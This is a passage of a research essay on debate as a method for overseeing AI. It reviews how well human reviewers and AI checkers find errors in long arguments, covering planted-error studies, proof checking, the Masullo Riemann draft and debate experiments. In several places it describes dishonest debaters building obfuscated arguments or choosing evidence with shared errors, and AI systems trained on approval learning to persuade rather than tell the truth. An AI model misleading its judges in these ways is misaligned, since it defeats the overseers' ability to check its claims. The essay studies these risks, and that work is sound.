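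Scientific conclusions are more promising. Researchers who pool many studies often repeat the analysis, leaving out one study at a time, to see whether the conclusion depends on any one of them. These rules can handle the kind of conclusion that passes this simple test of stability.

Adding evidence may also make an unstable argument stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works if each claim at the bottom of the argument has enough independent support. If a single piece of evidence about a claim is misleading 10% of the time, the majority of eleven independent pieces is misleading only about 0.03% of the time. Even a long conjunctive argument could rest on claims with this much support.

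The rules provide no way to check whether the evidence is independent. If all eleven pieces rely on the same faulty instrument, they may all be wrong at the same time in 10% of cases, and checking them one by one would not reveal the shared fault. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a 2026 forum post, points out that if the errors have a correlation of even 0.01, any amount of evidence is worth at most about 100 independent pieces. An arguer who chooses the evidence can also choose pieces that share a source of error.

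Nobody has measured how many important arguments are stable. In a discussion of prover-estimator debate, Jacob Pfau suggested testing this with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could invent a different proof that was also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof was more natural. Pfau didn't know what independent evidence that a proof was more natural would look like.

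### Whether this solves the 2020 problem

Beth Barnes, who had described the obfuscated arguments problem together with Christiano, was impressed by the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but not persuaded that it solved the problem. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes called their paper's title, with its claim of avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading. Pfau asked why the result shouldn't change people's minds, since it shows that a dishonest arguer can be beaten without anyone finding the flaw.

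Barnes replied that a judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part in 2020 was telling obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that look the same, and Barnes didn't think the new rules did this for the original examples. Irving agreed, and according to the post, the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

I think Barnes is right about this.

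The long honest arguments about physics depended on many claims at once, so the new rules would reject most of them along with the dishonest ones. Barnes also objected that the definition of stability ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate. That was true of the first version, but the corrected version lets errors accumulate, with a penalty that rises with ρ and becomes prohibitive for long conjunctive arguments.

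Barnes thinks debate might still work if obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. For instance, the people in the physics experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

The other possibility is a set of rules that can detect when the debaters understand a subject well enough to know which branch of an argument would contain a flaw. The proof that a primality test works is conjunctive and therefore unstable, but mathematicians can quickly tell whether one of its lemmas is right, which they can't do for claims about the factors of RSA-2048. None of the three sets of rules uses this difference. Li and colleagues include a similar possibility in their list of open problems, that Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice might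 get around the limit set by ρ.

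## How often human reviewers find errors that are there

Li and colleagues could calculate how often a critic who picks claims at random will catch a lie, because that depends only on the structure of the argument. Human reviewers instead look first for what they know tends to go wrong in their field, so only experiments can show how well they do. The usual method is to plant errors in a manuscript, send it to reviewers and count how many of the errors they report.

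### Errors planted in medical papers

The best-known experiments of this kind come from medical journals.

| Whose reviewers, and year of publication | Reviewers | Planted errors | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 1998 | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | 34% of the major errors |
| *BMJ*, 1998 | 221 | 8 | 25% |
| *BMJ*, 2004 and 2008 | 607 | 9 major and 5 minor in each of three papers | 29%, 30% and 33% of the major errors |
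| An orthopaedic journal, 2016 | 119 | 5 | under 20% |

In the first experiment, William Baxt and colleagues made up a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine. Reviewers missed most of the errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. In the second, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish. They hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither affected how many weaknesses the reviewers found.

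The third experiment was the largest. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. According to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, nearly a quarter of reviewers found at most one. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

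The orthopaedic experiment mainly tested whether reviewers favour famous authors. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87% of reviewers recommended acceptance when they could see the authors' names, and 68% when they couldn't. Seeing the names made no difference to the number of errors reviewers found, which averaged less than one out of five, according to ACSH's *Bias Found; Prestigious Scientists Publish Papers More Easily*.

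### Whether training helps

In an earlier study, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) also tested training. After reviewing the first paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop, some received a package to work through at home, and a control group got nothing. On the second paper, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 of the nine major errors and the home-study group 3.14, compared with 2.13 for the control group. Trained reviewers therefore found about one more error. Six months later, on the third paper, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

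Other trials give little reason to expect more from short courses. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, involving 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though results varied a good deal between trials. Schroter and colleagues mention observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics did better. Extended training may well help where a short course doesn't, but people who choose it probably differ from other reviewers in other ways too.

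### Reviewers who stop early

Scoring reviewers by how many errors they report may be unfair. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, took part in one of the *BMJ* experiments without knowing it. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalled telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws, and offering to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller report, which they never requested. The experiment would have credited Greenhalgh with finding three of eight errors, although the review gave the editors enough to make a decision.

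Reviewers who find only a small share of the errors can still have a high chance of finding at least one, and one fatal flaw is enough to defeat a conjunctive argument. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject a paper.

But stopping early can't explain most of the misses. If it did, reviewers who recommended rejection would have listed fewer errors than those who recommended acceptance, because only they had a reason to stop. In Baxt's experiment, they found 39% of the major errors, compared with 17% for those who recommended acceptance. Schroter and colleagues saw the same pattern. In the orthopaedic experiment, most reviewers recommended accepting the paper, so they can't have thought they had already found enough to reject it.

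Other features of the trials could have raised or lowered the number of errors found. The reviewers in Schroter's experiment were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study, so some may have made less effort. Others searched for the papers, worked out that someone had deliberately added errors, and looked harder. Only 48% of the reviewers assessed were eligible and agreed to take part, and those who later dropped out had found fewer errors than those who stayed.

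The result also depends on which errors researchers plant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on altered psychology papers, and its first set of errors was so obvious that the AI systems caught nearly all of them. Making harder errors required deleting text as well as changing it, so a reviewer had to notice that something was missing. A researcher can therefore raise or lower the detection rate by choosing different errors, and nobody knows which choice comes closest to the mistakes authors really make. The trials also counted only planted errors, so they didn't measure how often reviewers object to something that is fine.

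### Errors that nobody planted

*Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) gets around the problem by using mistakes that were already in a published study. The study, which tested stem cells as a treatment for heart failure, contained 39 discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements or results that can't both be true. For example, it reported that 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a certain condition, but each patient is 0.5% of the group, so no number of patients could produce that figure.

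The researchers asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures. On average, readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies. Most readers (62%) found none, and 82% missed the easiest one. Half the readers were medical students, but the typical reader who wasn't a student also found none.

These readers could find each contradiction without special knowledge, because both halves were on the page, but they had to compare one number with another. When the researchers asked them afterwards what they had looked at, only 30% described searching both of the main tables for discrepancies. Many had instead been reading the results for their meaning, as people normally do.

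A discrepancy isn't necessarily a flaw, since a misprinted percentage may not affect the conclusion, but it can be a sign of more serious problems. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (Cole, Nowbar and colleagues, 2015) compared 50 retracted reports of clinical trials with 50 unretracted ones. Three scientists who didn't know which reports had been retracted found at least one discrepancy in 84% of the retracted reports and 48% of the others. Treating three or more discrepancies as a warning sign would have flagged 70% of the retracted reports and 34% of the others.

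### Why more reviewers help less than expected

A journal can send a paper to several reviewers. If each has a 29% chance of noticing an error, and the chances are independent, three reviewers together will catch it

1 − 0.71³ ≈ 64%

of the time. With enough reviewers, hardly anything should get through.

The stem cell study shows that this calculation fails because some errors are much harder to notice than others. If each reader had a 4.7% chance of noticing any given discrepancy, the chance that all 260 would miss a particular one would be about four in a million. Yet all of them missed a figure implying that one patient had a heart failure grade of −24.8, on a scale that has no negative grades. Additional readers mostly find the easy errors again. However, the readers did find two discrepancies that Cole's team had missed in its own prolonged analysis of the paper.

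The comparison of retracted and unretracted reports can be used to estimate how many errors everyone missed. Together, the three scientists and a senior colleague found 479 discrepancies. Of these, 299 were found by only one of the three scientists, 78 by two and 69 by all three. The senior colleague found the other 33.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species they failed to see. If m observers work independently, f₁ is the number of species that only one of them saw and f₂ the number that exactly two of them saw, a standard estimate of the smallest plausible number of unseen species is

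((m − 1)/m) × f₁²/(2f₂)

For the three scientists, this gives about 380 missed discrepancies, compared with the 446 they found. Each scientist found an average of 221, which is 46% of the published list. Including the estimated 380 with the 446 lowers that average to about 27%. The estimate is rough, but it shows that a detection rate can look much higher than it is when it counts only the errors somebody found.

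Reviewers also differ in what they choose to criticise. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found that, in reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, one human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the points that another raised. The reviewer may still have noticed the rest, since reviewers leave out points they consider minor. Decisions vary too. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees judged the same submissions, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

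Errors that reviewers miss usually stay in print. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers confirmed 263 mistakes in 60 published AI papers and considered 86 of them substantive. The papers probably contained more, because the AI checker that suggested where to look missed 40% of planted errors in a separate test. By contrast, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) puts retractions at no more than a few per thousand papers.

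### Checking short proofs

Mathematical proofs should be easier to judge than medical papers, since the argument is supposed to contain everything a reader needs. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight undergraduates four short arguments, only one of which was a proof, for the claim that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. At first the students did no better than chance, but they improved when the interviewers' questions made them think again. Some objected to mistakes in a part of one argument that had no bearing on whether it was a proof.

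Students can also reject a flawed proof for bad reasons. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, describes an earlier study in which thirteen mathematics students judged a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two had a good mathematical reason. The detection rate is 46% if every rejection counts, but 15% if students also had to locate a real flaw.

Weber gave the same four arguments about multiples of 3 to eight professional mathematicians, and they could tell which was the proof. Six needed less than ten minutes for all four. They then got up to four harder arguments, of the kind found in an advanced undergraduate course. After 45 minutes, five of the mathematicians had only had time for two. None specialised in number theory, the subject of the arguments, but all were active researchers who had refereed papers. If two arguments at this level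 can take an expert 45 minutes, a careful reading of a hundred-page research paper could easily take weeks.

Experts don't always agree even about short proofs. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013) showed 109 research mathematicians an argument from undergraduate calculus, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and participants who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

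This makes it hard to say how many of them made a mistake. A mathematician whose standards require more justification for a step will think a colleague who accepts it has missed a flaw, while the colleague will consider the objection a false alarm. In Selden and Selden's experience, mathematicians usually settle such disagreements by going through the proof together, expanding the doubtful part until they accept it or find a mistake they can't fix, but the participants in the calculus study had no chance to do this.

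The disagreement may also be unusual. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus that the ones using standard methods were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a proof that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer, and they knew that their colleagues might not share their judgment of these two.

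Who a reader thinks wrote an argument can matter too. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they thought a colleague or an undergraduate had written them. This may be reasonable, since a colleague has probably checked a skipped step, while a teacher wants to know whether a student understands it. But a reader who assumes that the author checked a step is less likely to discover when that assumption is wrong.

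### How fast reviewers read

None of these experiments varied the length of the argument, so they can't show directly that flaws are harder to find in longer arguments. Research on software comes closer, because programmers often record how many lines they read and how long it takes them.

In a 2009 study, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analysed two sets of records, covering 371 and 246 programs, from a training method called the Personal Software Process. Programmers who use it review their own designs and code and record every defect they find, whether during the review or later. Kemerer and Paulk found that slower reviews caught a larger share of the defects, even after allowing for differences in the programmers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, design reviews caught nearly two thirds of the defects and code reviews caught more than half.

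A reviewer with ten hours can read a 2,000-line program at the recommended speed, but would have to read a 20,000-line program ten times as fast or leave most of it unread. So length can lower the detection rate even if no single line is harder to check. Dividing the longer program among ten reviewers would solve the time problem, but they might all miss a defect that only shows when someone compares two distant parts of the program.

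The study is a limited guide to criticism in general because the programmers were checking their own work, and an outsider might do better or worse. The programs were small exercises, and a defect counted only if somebody eventually found it. Time seems to have mattered less for the readers of the stem cell study. Those who spent longer tended to find more discrepancies, but the correlation was only 0.22, perhaps because many spent the extra time on something other than comparing numbers.

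### Flaws that lasted for years

Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem was only eight pages long, yet it stood for eleven years. The physicist Peter Guthrie Tait published another supposed proof in 1880, which also stood for eleven years before the mathematician Julius Petersen pointed out the gap in it. Once the problem seemed to be solved, few people had a reason to go through the details.

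The Russian mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, later described two errors in his own work. One was in a paper from the early 1990s that became part of the foundations of motivic cohomology. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used its results. In 1999 and 2000, Voevodsky lectured on it in Princeton while another Fields medallist, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was wrong as stated. He proved a weaker and more complicated version that was enough for everything people had used the lemma for, which explains why using the results had never exposed the mistake.

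Voevodsky thought this happened because mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from an author they trust and resembles arguments they know to be correct.

The other error was in a paper that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published in 1991. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to its main theorem, but he couldn't say where the proof went wrong, so the mistake could have been in the counterexample instead. The counterexample was complicated enough to need checking itself, so it lacked the usual advantage of being much simpler than the argument it refutes. Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until 2013, when he saw that Simpson was right.

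### Flaws that came to light quickly

In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The journal divided the manuscript of about 200 pages among six referees. One of them, Nick Katz, worked through his part line by line and emailed Wiles whenever he couldn't follow a step. Wiles could answer most of his questions quickly. In August Katz asked one that Wiles at first thought he had answered, but by the autumn it was clear the argument had a serious gap. Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor found a way around it in September 1994.

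Deolalikar's paper on P and NP, about a hundred pages long, began to circulate on 6 August 2010. Within days, dozens of researchers were discussing it on blogs and a shared website, including the Fields medallists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers. They could look for errors without reading it in order. Deolalikar argued that a certain problem must be hard because of how its solutions are arranged, but experts knew that computers can quickly solve another problem, XORSAT, whose solutions are arranged in much the same way. Others looked for the specific step that failed, and within a week Neil Immerman, an expert in the branch of logic that Deolalikar had used, had described what he considered fatal errors in the paper.

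Length doesn't explain which flaws lasted. The flaw in the shortest of these arguments went unnoticed for eleven years, while the flaws in the two longest were found within months in one case and days in the other. But these are famous cases, and the long arguments drew far more attention than an ordinary paper of the same length would. Hardly anyone reads a hundred-page paper by an unknown author about a minor problem, so a flaw in one may never appear in a list like this.

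A suspicious conclusion clearly helped reviewers in Deolalikar's case. Most experts believed that P and NP are different, but they doubted that the available methods could prove it, and they knew several tests that a failed attempt was likely to fail. Wiles's readers had no such test. His conclusion was true, his method was promising and he had an excellent reputation. The error in Voevodsky's lemma went unnoticed for years under the same conditions. The main difference seems to be that Katz had to understand every step and could ask Wiles about any he didn't. Deligne did much the same for Voevodsky. Even this kind of checking doesn't always settle whether a proof is correct. The referees of Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to stack spheres gave up before they could certify all of it.

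Katz had already heard this part of the proof in the spring of 1993, when Wiles went through it in a series of lectures at Princeton so that Katz could check it before the announcement. Katz didn't notice the gap. A few months later he had the same expertise and was reading the same argument, but now he could spend as long as he liked on each line.

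## How well AI systems find errors in long reasoning

AI systems can check every line of a long argument, as Katz did with his part of Wiles's proof. They don't get tired, so they might catch flaws that human reviewers never have time to find. How well they appear to do depends on the task used to test them.

### Flagging, locating and explaining

An AI checker can flag an argument as flawed, name the first wrong step, or explain what is wrong with it. Tests have mostly scored flagging, which a checker can partly get right by luck. A checker that flags twenty-step arguments at random with even odds, and then picks a step at random, will on average flag half of the flawed arguments but name the first wrong step in only one in forty of them.

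Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, published five collections of long solutions and arguments on which experts had marked or described the errors:

- 95 questions in mathematics, science and finance, each with a correct solution and a copy into which the AI model GPT-4 had put a mistake. The researchers checked every copy by hand.
- 319 medical exam questions, chosen so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong. Doctors wrote down what was wrong with its reasoning, typically spending 29 minutes on a question.
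- 452 AI-written arguments about law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. At least two experts reviewed every sentence.
- 191 advanced science questions with deliberately misleading solutions. Experts revised most of these so that a non-expert with internet access could easily believe them.
- 648 programming problems, half with a correct program and half with a subtly broken one, along with arguments for and against each program.

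The tests covered five AI models from 2024 and early 2025. The best models were about equally good at flagging flawed solutions, but differed more in how well they explained the errors. On the science questions, GPT-4o could tell flawed solutions from correct ones about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, but was much worse at describing the error.

Human experts showed a similar gap between flagging flaws and explaining them. Lawyers flagged 82% of the flawed sentences about law, but their explanations matched those of the original reviewers only 59% of the time. In medicine, a single doctor flagged 44% of the flawed answers and gave a matching explanation for 34%, and almost all the AI models did better. An AI model decided whether two explanations matched, so some mismatches may be differences in wording.

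The experts' expectations may also have mattered. Partway through the medical questions, Recchia and colleagues told the doctors that GPT-4 had got only 20% of them right. After that, the one doctor who reviewed every question agreed with GPT-4 58% of the time, down from 69%. The other doctors' agreement hardly changed.

The hardest arguments to criticise were those that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, such as correctly saying a program had a bug but pointing to the wrong line. Programmers' explanations of what was wrong with these arguments matched only 26% of the time. Such arguments are common. In 323 of the 648 cases where GPT-4 argued for the right verdict on a program, programmers found problems with its reasoning that a checker would miss if it judged arguments only by their conclusions.

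### Checking the answer instead of the argument

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested how much AI checkers rely on the conclusion. They took 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for AI systems, and had three leading models solve each one in numbered steps. The researchers planted no errors. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the 237 solutions, and two AI models debated where it was in all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but a false step.

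The errors were hard to locate, even for the people and models who made the labels. When the physicists and the AI debate both identified a first false step, the steps matched only 51% of the time. Some of the checkers' misses may therefore be reasonable disagreements about where an error starts.

Eight other AI models then acted as checkers, seeing only the question and the solution.

| Checker | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
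|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% |
| Fable 5 | 73% | 4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 46% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 26% |

Fable 5, made by Anthropic, caught nearly three quarters of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagged one sound solution in 25. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught more, but only because it flagged nearly everything. On average, the eight checkers named the first false step in 26.1% of the flawed solutions.

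Next, Yeadon and colleagues gave the checkers the correct final answer, with a warning that a solution can reach it and still contain a false step. The checkers missed 16.5% of the flawed solutions, down from 38.3%. But they named the exact step where the error occurred in only 37.9% of flawed solutions, and they blamed a later step in 34.7%, up from 20.9%. The checkers may have worked backwards from the wrong answer and stopped at a step that already depended on the mistake. Yeadon and colleagues think the results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

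Most of the improvement came from comparing answers. The detection rate rose by 30 percentage points for solutions with a wrong answer. It fell by 8 points for the 24 solutions with the right answer, a change small enough to be due to chance. A program that only compared final answers would have located no errors, but it would have distinguished flawed solutions from sound ones better than the average checker did.

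Missing an error in those 24 solutions was often harmless. In eight of them, the model that wrote the solution had corrected the error or dropped the line of thought that contained it. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the answer. Only two solutions had a flaw, meaning a false step that left the conclusion unsupported, and both reached the right answer by luck.

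The most worrying results came when Yeadon and colleagues told seven of the checkers that the wrong answers in 82 solutions were correct. The checkers flagged these solutions much less often than when they had no answer. Fable 5's detection rate fell from 83% to 19%. In 98 of the 177 cases where a checker had earlier found the exact error by itself, it now passed the solution.

The researchers also did the opposite, presenting a wrong answer as the correct one for 50 sound solutions, and the checkers flagged these solutions 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the new false alarms, the checker blamed a particular step in the middle, not just the final answer. A judge might reasonably think that such a precise objection had identified a real error.

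A checker can be misled unintentionally. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested six models on flawed solutions to school word problems and to harder mathematics problems. GPT-4o located the first error in 54% of the school solutions and 39% of the harder ones. When it was also given a correct worked solution, those figures rose to 64% and 44%. Random guessing would have located 18% and 10%.

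These models are now well out of date, but some of the reasons they failed may still apply. A worked solution is hard to compare with a student's attempt that uses a different method, because the steps don't match. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore asked each model to rewrite the correct solution to follow the student's method before looking for the error. With this extra step, GPT-4o located 49% of the errors in the harder problems.

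The method lowered the score of Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve mathematics problems, from 45% to 19% on the school problems, although the model could solve most of them itself. It often left the student's mistake in place and added new mistakes later, so that the final answer came out right. Across all six models, being able to solve a problem had little to do with being able to find the error in someone else's attempt.

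Some errors also show up long after they occur. When a student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to place the error at a much later step. Suppose Ana's friend misreads the map and puts the church two kilometres from the station when it is five. The walking and arrival times then follow correctly from the wrong distance. A critic may notice only that Ana's arrival time seems too early, and blame the arithmetic.

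Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, designed a method for tracing such errors back to their source:

1. The checker asks whether each step follows from the ones before it, and also whether the next step can rest on it.
2. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, the checker splits that part of the argument into smaller steps and looks again.
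3. It draws up a list of about five suspects, rewrites each one, and sees whether the inconsistency goes away.
4. It uses the results to choose the most likely source.

The method was tested on 400 school mathematics solutions from ProcessBench, a dataset in which people have marked the first error in each flawed solution. With the model Qwen2.5-72B, it located 77% of the errors, compared with 66% when the model read the whole solution once and gave a verdict. It accepted 91% of the sound solutions, compared with 93% for the single reading.

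The results were much worse for medical reasoning, where each statement can sound plausible even after the diagnosis has gone wrong. A smaller Qwen model located 40% of the errors with the new method, up from 18%, but it also rejected 29% of the sound arguments, up from 1%. All four models located fewer than half of the medical errors with every method Wang and colleagues tried.

The layout of an argument also affects how well models find errors in it. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models write out their reasoning one complete step at a time, then find the first error in each of their own wrong solutions. For comparison, the researchers ran the same steps together into continuous text and asked the models to quote the mistake.

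When the reasoning was split into numbered steps, the models flagged the first wrong step or an earlier one in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 67% for continuous text. This measure is lenient, since a model that always flagged step one would score 100%, but the larger models often flagged exactly the right step. There were no human labels, so three other AI models were used to locate each error. All three agreed 68% of the time.

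The reasoning was the same in both versions, but the numbered one was easier to check. This is some of the most direct evidence for the view that arguers should make their arguments checkable. However, the models were checking their own work, and the answer had already been identified as wrong.

### What length does

Wang and colleagues also varied the length of the reasoning directly. They used an addition puzzle in which later sums depend on earlier ones, so a bigger puzzle needs a longer chain of steps. They corrupted half of the solutions. Llama 3.3 70B then checked the solutions using an existing method, which tests only whether each part follows from what came before, and the researchers' own method, which also looks at what comes after.

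| Size of puzzle | Score when looking back only | Score when also looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 98% |
| 4 | 91% | 94% |
| 6 | 72% | 80% |
| 8 | 47% | 57% |

Since each step is only an addition, the length of the chain is probably the main reason for the fall. Looking ahead helps more in the bigger puzzles, where an error can carry through more steps before it shows. Newer models would surely do better than Llama 3.3 70B at these sizes, but they may decline similarly on longer chains.

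Other evidence on length is less clear. In Srivatsa and colleagues' tests, solutions to school problems averaged 5.9 steps and solutions to harder problems averaged 13.3. Every model did worse on the harder set when it had no worked solution to consult, but length can't be the only cause because the problems themselves were more difficult. In the physics study, the flawed solutions typically had 10 to 13 steps. An ordinary research proof is far longer than any of the solutions in these tests.

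Yeadon and colleagues had AI checkers judge solutions one step at a time with all later steps hidden, which made each judgement equally short. The checkers located 19.6% of the first errors, compared with 26.1% when they saw the whole solution. The lower rate may be partly because they could no longer see an error's consequences.

False alarms also accumulate when a checker judges every step separately. Fable 5 did very well, passing 96.7% of the sound solutions without objecting to any step. If those solutions had about ten steps each and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly object to at least one step in 28% of sound 100-step arguments and 97% of sound 1,000-step arguments. Someone would have to check each objection before accepting the argument.

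### Whole papers

AI checkers of scientific papers seem to do better than these figures suggest. The checkers tested by Zubeldia and colleagues and in *To Err Is Human* found about twice the share of planted errors that *BMJ* reviewers did, although the papers and the errors were too different for a close comparison.

A paper may also be easier to check than a proof of the same length. A checker can compare many of the paper's claims with a table, a formula or another paper, and can find a mistake in one section without following the rest. In a long proof, it may have to understand hundreds of pages of definitions before it can tell whether a step is wrong.

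### The Masullo draft

On 20 November 2026, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted *The Music of the Primes*, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo. It was meant to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a claim about where a family of functions connected with the prime numbers can equal zero. Masullo had started the work as a graduate student of Brian Conrad at Stanford and spent about twelve years on it, without using AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Conrad had been reading the draft for months.

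Vakil and Conrad had planned to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year, so that he could finish the draft and enough experts could check it before they announced anything. They changed their minds after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a machine-checked proof found with the AI model Claude, and they announced the proposed proof later the same day. Vakil called his post a "Hurried Announcement". About eight hours later he added that "several people have contacted me to report problems in the proposed proof", which they had found with the help of different AI models.

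The technology site APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) outlines Masullo's argument. The mathematician Alain Connes had found a formula relating prime numbers to the zeros of these functions, but it worked for only finitely many primes at a time. Masullo tried to extend it to all primes by splitting a huge calculation into pieces and showing that nearly all of them contribute nothing. A final step was supposed to rule out zeros off the line where the hypothesis puts them. The argument works only if both the extended formula and the final step hold.

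The Chinese news agency 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) describes three problems, based on a summary by the mathematician John Baez:

- A key calculation might be wrong.
- Another inference did not hold.
- The part that should have reached the final conclusion contained only placeholder text. The draft did not yet state or prove its main theorem.

Anyone could confirm from the draft that the last part was missing. The other two problems, the calculation and the inference, are matters of mathematical judgement, and it isn't clear that the critics were right about them. Masullo said that the draft was not fit to submit or circulate, and that he had known it contained many errors. Conrad said it was undergoing major revision. The Indian news agency IANS (2026) reports that Vakil said Masullo would have to resolve the problems before the proof could be accepted. These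 statements confirm that the draft was unfinished, but not that the calculation or the inference was wrong.

Conrad may have known about some of these problems before anyone else read the draft. Conrad had given Masullo a lot of feedback, and 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026) reports that the two already knew of scattered gaps. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI found in eight hours what an expert had missed in months. The people who wrote to Vakil presumably picked out the objections they found convincing, and nobody can calculate a false alarm rate without knowing how many others the AI models produced.

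The speed is still impressive, since few people could even read 940 pages of number theory in eight hours. But it is much easier to find some problem in a draft with many errors than to find the only flaw in a finished proof. Suppose a checker has a 10% chance of noticing any particular error, independent of the others. If a draft contains fifty errors, the checker has a 99.5% chance of noticing at least one, but if a proof contains only one error, the checker has a 90% chance of missing it.

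## Whether judges side with the critic who is right

The people who wrote to Vakil about Masullo's draft presumably had to decide which of the AI models' objections to believe. Finding a flaw does little good if the judge sides with the arguer anyway, and a judge who believes every confident critic will reject sound arguments too. Researchers have run debates on questions with known answers to see how often the right side wins.

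### Debaters, advisers and judges

In the usual experiment, a question has one right and one wrong answer. Two debaters who know more than the judge defend opposing answers, and the judge reads the exchange and chooses one. Other judges hear from a single expert who defends the wrong answer half the time, an arrangement called consultancy. Some judges get no help.

Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy, meant it as a worst case. If people train an AI system by rewarding answers they like, and they can't tell true answers from false ones, the system may learn to give convincing answers rather than true ones. But the comparison favors debate, because a judge who believed every consultant would be right only half the time, whereas in a debate one side always defends the right answer.

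A single adviser can mislead people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people weren't confident to begin with, AI models could argue them into false beliefs as easily as true ones. Falsehoods were less persuasive than truths only among people who were already confident of the truth. Someone judging an argument too long to check will usually start out unsure.

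### Quotations from a hidden text

In the first experiments of this kind, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write convincing cases for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports that judges who hadn't read the whole text did no better with these arguments than without them. The team then added a round of counter-arguments, but *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports that this didn't help either.

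Michael and colleagues had more success with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The judges couldn't see the story, but the debaters could quote it, and the software marked each quotation as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. A difference that large would arise about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

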